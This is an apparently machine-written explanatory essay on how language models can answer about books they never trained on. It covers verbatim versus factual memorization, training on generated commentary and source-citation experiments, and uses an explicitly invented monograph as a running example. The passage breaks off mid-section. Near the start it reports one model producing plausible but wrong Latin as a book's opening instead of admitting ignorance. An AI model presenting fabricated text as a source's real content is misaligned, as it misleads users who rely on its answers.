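# How language models confuse having read a text with having read about it

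## What it can mean for a language model to have read a text

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it on a large collection of documents, the training data, and afterwards it can answer questions about many of the books, papers and reports in that collection. It can also answer questions about books missing from the training data if other documents in it discuss them. A user who asks what a book argues gets a fluent paragraph either way, and can seldom tell from it whether the training data included the book or only a few reviews of it.

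*Did the AI Read This?* (2026), an AI-assisted note from Source Library, a digital library of early books, gives an example. The library asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for the opening of Cornelius Drebbel's *Tractatus duo de Natura Elementorum*, a rare Latin alchemical treatise printed in Hamburg in 1621, and got 680 characters of plausible scholastic Latin that did not match the book's actual opening. Given the same request, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said it did not know.

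### Tokens, weights and prompts

A tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. During training, the software compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a passage. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Each passage has a lasting effect on the model only through these adjustments, which are mixed with those from all the other passages.

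Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write the probability that a model produces a particular continuation as a product:

$$q(y_1,\dots,y_\ell \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p,\, y_{<t})$$

Here *p* is the prompt, the text the model starts from, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the continuation's earlier tokens. The formula shows why a book's wording is much harder to reproduce than its gist. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it reproduces a 50-token sentence exactly about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it succeeds about three times in five. A good summary might let a model get the sense of a sentence right, but to reproduce 50 exact tokens, the model must be nearly certain of each one. For ordinary prose, that usually means the training data contained the sentence or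 something very close to it.

Researchers call it verbatim memorization when a model's weights store a training passage well enough for the model to reproduce it word for word or nearly so. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) stress that they do not mean a model "contains" its data in the sense that anyone could retrieve any passage at will. Models fail to memorize much of their training data, and extraction (getting a model to output memorized text) fails on some of what they do memorize.

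A model can also answer from a document in the prompt. If a user pastes in a chapter, or a search tool fetches it, the model can copy the words from there. Cooper and colleagues tested an extreme case of this by telling a version of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, to repeat 3,000 sequences from that data and 3,000 comparable sequences from outside it. The model reproduced both sets at the same rate, so its copying did not show which sequences it had been trained on. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. A closed-book question, which the model must answer without seeing the text it asks about, draws only on this knowledge. Having read a book and having read about it become hard to tell apart when the questions are closed-book.

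### A ladder of exposure

Suppose that in 1987 a historian called Pell published a 312-page monograph, *Harbour Dues at Wexmouth*. The title suggests a study of a port's trade. The port's recorded income falls after 1660, but Pell argues that trade held steady and the clerks stopped writing down the ships. To support this, Pell compares the customs ledger with the harbour pilots' logbooks, and admits on page 212 that the logbooks for four of the years are missing.

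The training data might hold the full text of the monograph, only passages that other historians quoted, or a detailed summary such as a long review. It might hold even less, such as a passing description in someone's introduction ("Pell's work on customs fraud") or a citation with only the author, title and year. Anything less than the full text is secondhand exposure. The table gives the most that each of these could let a model answer.

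| Training data held | That the book exists | Its thesis | Its argument | Its wording | What is on page 212 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where memorized | Only if the copy kept its page numbers |
| Quoted passages | Yes | Sometimes | In fragments | The quoted lines | Only if a quotation from that page gives its number |
| Detailed summary | Yes | Yes | In outline | No | Only if the summary cites the page |
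| Passing description | Yes | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Bare citation | Yes | A guess from the title | No | No | No |

These entries are upper limits, based on what each kind of text contains. Experiments are needed to show how much of that information ends up in the weights. Plain-text copies of books often lose their page breaks, so a model trained on the whole monograph could be unable to identify what is on page 212, while a model trained only on a hostile review ("Pell concedes, p. 212, that four years of logbooks are lost") could get it right. A correct answer about a detail is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model was trained on the full text. With only the title to go on, the most likely guess is that Pell describes a port in decline, which is roughly the opposite of the monograph's thesis.

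Quoted passages blur the line between having read a book and having read about it, because they give a model some of the book's actual wording without the whole text. Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, studied this with a name cloze task, in which the model must supply a character's name that has been blanked out of a passage containing no other names. They tested OLMo 7B at fourteen points during its training, on four novels. For the two in the public domain, *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, accuracy rose sharply near the end, where the training corpus places its literature. The two copyrighted novels showed no such rise. Yet as early as step 50,000, out of more than 550,000, the model supplied a correct name for *The Silmarillion*. The researchers think this is probably because excerpts and quotations were scattered across the web pages in the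 corpus. The evidence is only suggestive, since the study covered four books and the researchers could not match the test points to particular parts of the data.

The same study found that a model can answer some items correctly without having learned the text's wording. Filters that remove names leave words like "Muggles", and a model that associates the word with Harry Potter can guess the hero's name. Always naming the main character would have scored 29.48% on the English items, far higher than any model did. ChatGPT's answers for *The Silmarillion* look like guesses of this kind. It never gave "Melkor", the right answer for eight passages, and four times it wrongly answered "Aragorn", a hero of Tolkien's much more widely discussed *The Lord of the Rings*. A model would probably make such errors if its training data contained plenty of discussion of Tolkien but it had learned little of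 this book's text. OpenAI has not published the data that would settle whether this happened.

A real book usually appears in the training data in more than one form. The data will contain a famous novel's full text along with quotations, summaries and citations of it, while a monograph like Pell's may appear only in a dozen footnotes.

### What counts as the text

The question "was this text in the training data?" has no single answer, even when the data is open for inspection. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines a journalist who persuades a court to make a developer hand over ten trillion tokens of training data and must then decide what to search for. An exact copy is easy to define, but the data might instead contain the article with different capitalization, in Chinese, or completely reworded.

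Researchers usually test whether a text was in the training data by looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. Liu and colleagues count a sequence as a member of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram with any document there. Setting *n* to the full length of the sequence requires an exact copy, while smaller values allow looser matches. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. For every one of these that the researchers looked up, the data still contained near-duplicates. When they instead removed anything that shared even five tokens in a row with the sequences, the new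 models completed only about 1% of them, and these tended to be predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

An exact-copy definition of membership counts as absent some texts that the model has, for practical purposes, trained on. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues fix a length and a tolerance, and count a sequence as a member if the training data contains any sequence of that length within the tolerance. This handles typing errors and reprints, but it helps less with ordinary overlap between documents. *SoK* (2024), a critical review of membership tests, cites a finding that Wikipedia articles outside one training set shared on average 32.5% of their 7-token runs with articles inside it, and suggests that such partly seen texts behave as "quasi-members". *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) likewise argues that high overlap makes it ambiguous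 which texts are members.

N-gram matching misses translations and paraphrases. The evidence comes from work on benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, so it applies to books only by analogy. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two Nvidia models, describes Chinese translations of English mathematics problems in candidate training data. The translations shared almost no n-grams with the originals but would still have taught the answers, so the developers removed them. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which documents a large corpus of machine-translated training text, warns of the same problem with translated test items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search of the open Olmo models' training data for passages that matched test items in meaning. These made up a tiny part of the corpus, yet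 most test items had at least one match, and standard cleaning methods removed few of these passages.

A test question is short, and almost all of its value is in the answer, which translation preserves. By contrast, a Chinese edition of the monograph *Harbour Dues at Wexmouth* would keep Pell's thesis, his argument and the content of page 212, but none of the English wording. A thorough paraphrase of the book would be hard to distinguish from a very long summary.

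From here on, a model counts as having trained on a source text only if its training data included a complete or nearly complete copy in the original language, close enough that a reader would call it the same text. Scanning errors and changed punctuation do not matter. A translation is a separate case. A paraphrase counts as secondhand exposure, and so does a quoted passage, even though a search for that passage alone would find it in the training data. Much of the technical literature works with sequences of about 50 tokens, and a positive result for one sequence does not show that the model trained on the book it comes from.

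Source Library also distinguishes between a model trained on a particular file and one trained on any source that contains or describes the work, such as a modern edition or an encyclopedia article. As a check, the library took ten books that its own detector rated as known to AI models and ten that it rated as unknown, and gave a model the first eighty characters of each scan to continue. The continuations barely overlapped with the true text in either group (0.099 for the known books and 0.084 for the unknown ones, on a scale from 0 to 1). Twenty books is a small sample, and the scans may contain errors, but the result is consistent with the idea that a model can write a good deal about a work without being able to reproduce a line of the scanned copy.

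### Readers who have not read

People also have trouble telling where their knowledge came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people judge the source of a memory. In an encyclopedia entry with the same title, Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain that a memory typically has no label identifying its source. People infer the source from the memory's features, such as what they saw, where they were and what they were thinking at the time. This inference can go wrong. For example, people who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. Mistakes also become more common as two sources grow more alike, which suggests that a book and a long review of it should be easy to confuse.

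Scholars also cite papers they know only secondhand as if they had read them, and misprints in their references sometimes reveal it. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined some 4,300 citations of a well-known 1973 physics paper and found 196 with misprints. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one of them appeared 78 times. Two people are unlikely to mistype a page number in the same way by accident, so a repeated misprint suggests that someone copied the reference from another paper's bibliography. If the 45 who introduced a misprint had looked at the original and the other 151 had not, the share of readers is at most 45/196, or 23%. A fuller model, in which copyists can add misprints of their own, lowered the estimate to about 20%. Even this may be too high, since it counts as a reader anyone who took the reference from a trustworthy source.

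Critics replied that a person can copy a reference and still read the paper. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a follow-up on twelve papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury conceded that they could not rigorously rule this out, though they thought it the less natural assumption. They estimated that 70–90% of citations were copied. Their estimate for physics papers in general was milder, with about one in three citers having read the paper, because people are more likely to come across a little-cited paper directly. The study measures copying well, but it only infers how many citers read the paper.

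The comparison with language models holds in part, since in both cases writing about a text can stand in for the text, and the audience cannot easily tell. But a historian who copied Pell's details from a rival's bibliography without opening the book can usually work that out by thinking back. A language model cannot think back to reading a book, even one that was in its training data in full. It is trained on sequences of tokens from many documents, without forming a memory of a place, a date or a cover. The weights may still hold some statistical trace of where a fact came from, but that would differ from remembering having read the book.

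The misprint method does not work as well for language models either. Suppose three reviews misdate Pell's ledger and a model repeats the wrong date. The model evidently got the date from the reviews, but its training data may also have included the monograph, with the correct date outnumbered three to one. If a user asks the model whether it has read Pell, it generates the reply by next-token prediction, as it does everything else it writes. Whether such replies deserve any trust depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

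## What a model learns from a text and what it learns from descriptions of it

A model can learn about a book only what its training data contains, and it often learns much less. A model can train on a passage hundreds of times, reproduce it word for word, and still fail a simple question about what it says. Another model can answer the question without being able to reproduce a line of the passage. Models learn to reproduce a passage mainly from copies of the book, and to answer questions about it mainly from writing about the book.

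The first ability is verbatim memorization. The second is factual memorization, a term Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) use in *FictionalQA*. They test it by asking the model about facts that appeared in its training data only in documents.

Next-token prediction can teach a model either the wording of a text or the fact it states, depending on how the data presents that fact. Suppose Pell's monograph contains the sentence "After 1660 the clerks ceased to enter the colliers", and the training data holds forty copies of it. Training on each copy makes the same tokens more probable after the same earlier tokens, so the model can predict the sentence perfectly by learning only which word follows which. Now suppose the data instead holds forty reviews that each make the point in different words. No single sequence of tokens helps predict all forty, but an association between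 Pell, the clerks and the unrecorded coal ships does, because it applies in any wording. The model can also use that association to answer questions about the monograph.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe the effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated result in the research on memorization. The evidence on varied restatement comes from fewer controlled experiments.

### Documents about invented events

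Real books are poor material for such experiments because it is hard to know which facts about them a model has already learned elsewhere. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 100 events. For each event, it wrote a short premise, then a fact sheet listing people, places, dates and causes, and then fifteen documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It also wrote 7,500 questions about these 1,500 documents. The researchers discarded duplicates and any question that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the document, which left 3,036.

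They then continued training several open models from the Llama and Gemma families on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. During the first few passes through the invented documents, the models got better at predicting other documents about the same events, which they had not trained on. With further training this improvement reversed, while verbatim memorization kept growing until the models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of many of the invented documents exactly. When the researchers raised the share of invented documents to half or all of the data, the models seemed to memorize them verbatim from the start, without generalizing.

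Models trained only on the fact sheets memorized them almost immediately but improved least on the questions, while models trained on the varied documents improved most. However, there were so few fact sheets that the models went through them far more often than through the documents, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of low variety from the effect of heavy repetition.

A more serious difficulty is that the models also improved on questions about events they had never read about. In one version of the experiment, the researchers withheld all documents on a third of the events. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on four-option questions then rose from 31.91% to 45.31% for events in its training data, and almost as much, from 30.51% to 43.44%, for the withheld events. Training on web text alone produced no such gain, so the invented documents did help, but mostly not by teaching the model about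 particular events.

Part of the explanation is that nearly a third of the questions included a nonsensical wrong option, "Western and Eastern". In more than a quarter of the questions that the model learned to answer, it had originally picked that option. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned mostly general patterns and perhaps a little about specific facts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when verbatim memorization happens than about how models learn facts. It also shows that a model can get better at multiple-choice questions about a text without training on the text or any description of it.

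### One wording or many

An earlier experiment with smaller models avoids most of this problem, because the models could not have worked out the answers from general patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's date of birth, city of birth, university, field of study, employer and city of work. The details were random, except that the employer determined the city of work.

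They trained a model of 124 million parameters from scratch on all the biographies, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had seen the biography of everyone in the test, but no questions about them. The table shows the share of test questions it answered correctly.

| Biographies in the training data | Correct answers |
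|---|---|
| One wording per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording per person, in one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording per person, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings per person, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings per person, in random order | 96.6% |

When each biography had only one wording, with its facts in a fixed order, the model memorized the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text leading up to a fact, it predicted the fact's first token more than 99% of the time. Yet it correctly answered fewer than one in ten questions about the people. It did much better on birth dates (33%), which always came directly after the name, than on anything else. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a model more than five times as large and as many as 1,350 passes through the data, but accuracy stayed close to zero.

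To find out why, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity at a chosen point in a text. In the model that had seen one wording, a probe placed early in the biography identified the employer only about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The probe succeeded only at the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding sentences together, roughly as if a birthday in October and a degree from MIT implied a job at Meta. A question gives the person's name without those sentences, so the model lacked what it needed to recall the employer. In the model that had seen five shuffled wordings, a probe placed right after the person's name identified all six facts nearly every time.

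Repeating the name had a similar effect. The five wordings normally gave the full name once and then used "he" or "she". With the sentences in a fixed order, a probe placed right after the name identified the employer 5.5% of the time. This rose to 98.1% when every sentence used the full name. This matters for books because reviewers tend to give the author and title close to the claims they discuss, while a page in the middle of Pell's monograph describes the customs ledger without mentioning Pell or the title, except perhaps in a running head.

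Two findings suggest that the 9.7% figure doesn't apply directly to commercial models. Allen-Zhu and Li found that accuracy reached 86.6%, even with one biography per person, when they mixed questions about half of the people into the initial training. Giving some people varied biographies, as celebrities have in real life, also substantially improved answers about the people who had only one. Ordinary training data contains many questions with answers and many descriptions of well-known people and books, so a large model should recall more from a single description than these small models did.

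### Real texts and generated commentary

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to directly comparing training on books with training on writing about them. The researchers took 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total, from a reading-comprehension test called QuALITY. The test has 4,609 four-option questions about these texts, and the researchers added the title and author to each question so that a model could answer it without being shown the text.

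One version of Llama 3 8B was trained further on the texts themselves. Another was trained on 455 million tokens that GPT-4 had written about them using a method called EntiGraph. For each text, GPT-4 listed the people, places and concepts, then wrote passages explaining how two or three of them at a time were related in the text.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with no further training | 39.49% |
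| After training on the texts | Below 39.49% |
| After training on generated writing about the texts | 56.22% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The model trained on commentary scored much higher than the one trained on the texts, which scored lower than a model with no further training.

The comparison is imperfect because the commentary was 350 times as long as the texts. Yang and colleagues also suggest that heavy training on a small, narrow set of documents may have damaged the general English of the model trained on the texts themselves. Its poor score may partly reflect this damage rather than how little it learned. But quantity alone does not explain the result. When the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase the texts repeatedly, up to 38 million tokens, accuracy rose more slowly than with EntiGraph's commentary. They point out that lecture notes and forum discussions about linear algebra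 analyse and apply a textbook's ideas as well as rewording them.

The advantage of training on commentary extended beyond multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked the models to summarize the texts from the title and author alone, and had GPT-4 check the claims. When they asked for more detail, the model trained on the texts made more false claims and added few of the main points. The model trained on commentary added more of the main points, with only a small increase in false claims.

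Since GPT-4 wrote the commentary from the texts, it was not meant to contain any new facts about them. Yang and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple mathematical model. A book involves *V* entities, and it states the relation between any ordered pair of them with probability *p* = λ/*V*. A language model trained on the book learns exactly these relations and infers nothing further. The commentary repeatedly picks a pair at random. If a chain of stated relations connects the two (A to B, then B to C), it states the missing relation (A to C) outright. After *t* such steps, the share of all possible relations that the language model knows is approximately

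$$\mathrm{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1-\sum_{k}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

*C* is the most that commentary can add, and μ(*k*) is the share of pairs that the commentary reaches at rate *a*ₖ. Commentary reaches some pairs quickly and others slowly, so accuracy rises steeply at first and then levels off. In the simplest case, *C* = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of ρ = *e*^(λ(ρ−1)). With 1,000 entities and λ = 2, the book states 0.2% of the possible relations outright, and unlimited commentary would bring the total to about 64%. No chain connects the remaining pairs, so this kind of commentary cannot supply them.

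A formula of this form closely fits the accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured. Real language models do make some inferences, so the numbers in the example are only illustrative. But the mechanism is plausible for a book like Pell's. The monograph might describe the ledger in chapter 2 and the pilots' logbooks in chapter 5, and discuss "the discrepancy" in chapter 7. A reviewer states the whole argument in one sentence, saying that the logbooks show ships that the ledger leaves out, so trade did not fall.

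In the doctoral thesis *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang (2026) notes that specialized subjects lack the forum threads, blog posts and alternative explanations that make ordinary subjects easy for a model to learn. Most scholarly books lack them too. Yang also describes a way to generate such writing during a model's initial training. A second program, trained on the same data, turns existing documents into related new ones, such as a critical essay based on a novel. With computing power held equal, the added documents gave up to 60% of the improvement that unlimited fresh data would have given. That figure measures improvement in predicting text in general, not in knowledge of any particular novel. If developers adopt the method widely, some of what models learn about novels will come from machine-written criticism.

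### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for a similar gap between storing a fact and recalling it in thirteen models, including the much larger GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to just before the fact and checked whether it could supply what came next. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they would ask where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

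GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this test, but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Well-known and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25% in recall. When the models could reason at length before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

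The definitions widen the gap somewhat, because a model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passed all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues also measured how well known a fact was by visits to the Wikipedia page, which is only a rough guide to how often other documents repeat it. Even so, the pattern resembles the one found with the biographies, and it appears with real facts and in far more capable models. A model trained on Pell's monograph might correctly continue a paragraph pasted from chapter 5 but fail when a user asks by title what Pell found in the logbooks. Someone who tried only the question about the logbooks could wrongly conclude that the training data did not include the book.

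### Why a model may know an unread book better

Suppose one model has trained on a single scan of the monograph *Harbour Dues at Wexmouth* and a few footnotes that cite it. A second model has never trained on the monograph, but in its world the book started a quarrel among historians, and its training data contains forty reviews, a chapter of rebuttal, several sets of lecture notes and an encyclopedia entry. A user asks both models why the port's recorded income fell after 1660.

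The first model has seen each of Pell's sentences once. Over 312 pages, however, Pell restates the main thesis many times in different words, which a six-sentence biography has little room to do, so the model may learn a fair amount about clerks who stopped writing down ships. It has had fewer chances to connect this with the title in the user's question, because most pages do not mention the title. Training software also often cuts long documents into segments, so most of the monograph may reach the model without its title page.

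The second model was trained on dozens of differently worded passages that contain Pell's name, the title and the thesis together, which is close to the conditions under which Allen-Zhu and Li's model answered best. It will therefore probably give the better answer, and the user would have no reason to suspect that its training data lacked the book. A correct answer about a book's content mostly indicates that the training data included that content in enough different forms, and for a much-discussed book, most of those forms will be commentary.

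This conclusion is an inference, because none of these experiments trained one model on a real book and another on its actual reviews. Yang and colleagues came closest, but their commentary was far more thorough than any reviewer's, averaging about 1.7 million tokens for each text of about 5,000 tokens. Forty reviews of a long monograph would cover much less of it. The advantage of commentary should be greatest for the thesis, which every reviewer restates, and should shrink quickly for anything more specific. This advantage also matters less for a classic if the training data contains many copies of it alongside extensive criticism, because a model can then learn both the wording and the facts.

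### What the reviews leave out and what they add

The second model can learn only the wording of the monograph that the reviewers quoted. If thirty reviewers all quoted the same sentence, its training data contains thirty copies of that sentence, and the model could well have memorized it. A user who asks for a famous line from the book would then get it word for word, and might take this as proof that the model had trained on the whole text. Asking for the sentence after that line would be a better test.

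The reviews would also give the model a poor idea of how the book unfolds. Pell might spend four chapters letting the reader believe in the decline before introducing the logbooks. Most reviewers would open with the thesis, so the model would probably describe the book as opening with it too. The reviews would omit most smaller details. Reviewers would mention the four lost years of logbooks on page 212 because these weaken the argument, but they would have little reason to mention a pilot's name or a doubtful tonnage conversion in a footnote.

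Yang and colleagues' results suggest that even very extensive commentary leaves something out. When they gave the commentary-trained model the relevant passages from the original texts, its accuracy rose from 56.22% to 62.60%. Part of that gain may arise only because answering is easier with a passage at hand than from memory.

A book's omissions are even harder to learn from reviews. If none of the forty reviews mentions smuggling, Pell may have ignored it, or the reviewers may have found Pell's account of it dull. The second model can't tell which. The first model could in principle do better, because its training data included the entire book. But the book contains no sentence like "this book does not discuss smuggling", so the model would have to recall enough of the text to notice the absence. If a reviewer complains that Pell ignores smuggling, a model could learn of the omission more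 easily from the complaint than from the book.

Reviews and later scholarship also contain things that the book does not. A historian might use Pell's findings to argue that the port's officials were corrupt, and others might then cite the monograph as a study of customs fraud. Pell wrote only that the clerks stopped recording ships, which could have been due to laziness or a change in the rules. A model that has learned from this later work may report fraud as Pell's own thesis. It can also pick up factual mistakes, such as a wrong date for the ledger that several reviewers copy from one another. Models learn facts best from varied restatements, so a model is more likely to learn the mistake if each reviewer words it differently.

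Adding the monograph to the training data might not correct such errors. The model would have one account in which the clerks merely stopped recording ships, and dozens of differently worded accounts in which they committed fraud. The evidence from the biographies suggests that the model would recall the fraud version more easily when a user asks what Pell argued.

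## Whether the weights keep a record of where something was learned

A model that reports fraud as Pell's thesis could avoid the mistake if its weights recorded that the fraud claim came from later articles and the claim about the clerks came from the monograph. This information, called provenance, identifies the training document from which the model learned something. Developers can train a model to store some of it, but ordinary training seems to leave only faint and partial traces.

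### What the training objective rewards

During training, software adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a passage of *n* tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *q* is the probability that the model gave the token that actually came next, so good predictions make the loss small. The formula depends only on the tokens of the passage, so a file name, publisher or web address affects it only if it appears in the passage as text. A model therefore learns about a source only as far as this helps it predict tokens.

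Suppose one page reads: "Pell shows that the clerks stopped recording ships. Pell dates the change to 1660. Pell concedes that four years of logbooks are missing." A model that associates Pell with clerks and logbooks will better predict the words after each "Pell", so training on the page strengthens that association. A second page states the same facts without naming anyone. Associating them with Pell would not help the model predict any token on that page, so training on it doesn't create the association.

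Reviews mostly resemble the page that names Pell, so training on them can firmly link Pell to the thesis. But this link only records whose thesis it is. To record that it learned the thesis from a particular review, the model would also have to associate the thesis with the reviewer, whose name may appear only once, in the byline.

Knowing the source can still help prediction indirectly, because an encyclopedia and a gossip forum use different words. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each page's web address in front of its text made training more efficient. Topic labels worked about as well, which suggests that the addresses helped mainly by grouping similar pages.

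Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared training with a page's web address placed before its text and after it. When the address came first, the model could use it but did not have to predict it. In this setup, a model of 1.5 billion parameters needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores that ordinary training reached with 100 billion. When the address came last, the model had to predict it, which brought almost no benefit on the benchmarks. The average score was 46.8, against 46.7 for ordinary training. Predicting a detailed label for the page's topic and format helped slightly more, raising the average to 47.3. The benchmarks tested general knowledge, so they did not measure how well the models learned the addresses.

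In a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li found that when passages begin with a domain name, a model can detect on its own which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them. A model can use the source this way while learning a fact and still be unable to name it later.

### Training a model to cite its sources

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, added an identifier to the text of every training document so that predicting the source reduced the loss. Their corpus had 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document. The identifier joined the first three letters of the people's surnames in random order, so a document about Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin was labelled "bro-goo-aus-joh".

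They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents and compared three places for the identifier: at the start of the document, at the end, and after every sentence. In a second stage, they taught the model to answer questions and follow each answer with the identifier of the supporting document. They used only half the documents for this stage and tested the model on the other half. During the test, software restricted the model's citations to identifiers in the corpus.

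When each document had one identifier, at the start or the end, the model cited poorly on the half that the second stage had left out. When an identifier followed every sentence, the model put the right document first for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. Khalifa and colleagues think a single identifier becomes associated with the whole document, while a question supplies only one fact from it. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models had a similar difficulty with employers.

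In another method, the researchers put the identifier only once, at the end of each document, and taught the model to answer, recite the rest of the document and then give the identifier. The recitation restored the context in which the model had learned the identifier. Citing improved to a reasonable level, but each answer became longer.

The model might have guessed the right document from the surnames in the identifiers. To check, the researchers took 352,000 pairs of questions about different people with the same surname and compared the model's ten most likely identifiers for each question. The average overlap was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model was not just matching surnames. With random eight-digit identifiers, it still put the right document first 39.8% of the time.

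Putting an identifier after every sentence added about 80% to the number of training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. It did not make the model worse at answering questions, and 88.8% of its answers were correct, compared with 80.9% after training without identifiers. The method also needed several versions of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Copying facts into other documents helped the model answer questions but did not help it cite. Documents with more facts were harder to cite, and the documents tested had only about two to eight facts each, far fewer than the thousands in a 312-page monograph.

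### Citing real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) then tried longer and messier documents in *Cite Pretrain*: Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents written after the model's original training. They used each document's title as its identifier. In what they call passive indexing, the title follows each stretch of 768 tokens.

Active indexing adds generated questions and answers to the training data. Some questions name a document and ask about its contents, which trains the model to recall facts from a title. Others require the model to combine several documents and cite a title for each claim, which trains it to recall the source of a fact. These additions came to 2.75 billion tokens, on top of the original 390 million. After each kind of training, the researchers taught the model to cite and tested it without showing it the documents. The table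 gives the percentage of its citations that were correct.

| Model and training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no further training on the documents | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, shown three examples | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not tested |

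For Wikipedia and the web pages, a citation counted as correct if the cited document supported the claim. For the other two sets, the citation had to match the document the question came from, so citing another paper that also supported the answer counted as wrong.

GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers, but none of its citations matched. The comparison with the Qwen models is somewhat unfair because the researchers restricted those models to a list of valid titles but could not do the same for GPT-4.1, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the papers it had trained on. Even so, a model can evidently answer questions about the contents of papers well without being able to name them. Citing Wikipedia is easier because an article's title is usually the name of the thing it describes, so a model can often guess the title from the subject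 of the answer.

Huang and colleagues also measured how often the models produced the right title for an invented document from different prompts. After passive indexing, the model produced the right title 27.0% of the time when given the full document, but only 7.8% when given a question and its own answer. More passes through the same data raised the full-document score to 74.6% but lowered the question-and-answer score to 6.0%. With active indexing, the scores were 95.2% for full documents and 54.2% for questions and answers. A model can therefore learn to produce the right title after a full text but still fail to produce it after a fact from that text.

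The model with active indexing did more than pick the title that sounded most like the answer. In a ranking of all 6,822 titles by similarity to the question and answer, the correct one came 208th on average. On questions where the titles gave little help, about 40% of the model's citations were still correct.

None of this would settle whether a model had trained on Pell's monograph. The questions generated in active indexing are writing about a document, and like reviews, they pair its title with its facts in many wordings. A model could learn from reviews alone to correctly cite *Harbour Dues at Wexmouth* for the missing ships. Separate identifiers for the monograph and each review, like those Khalifa and colleagues used, might let a model keep them apart. Their experiment could not test this because it allowed each fact only one source document.

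### Traces that form unprompted

Several experiments have looked for signs of where models learned something when the models were trained without identifiers or citation exercises, although the experimenters still had to arrange the data so that there was something to find.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source with a good record. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of data. This set contained questions and answers about famous people, with a meaningless alias in place of each name. Separate definitions stated which person each alias meant, and each began with one of two random strings. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers, and those with the other never did.

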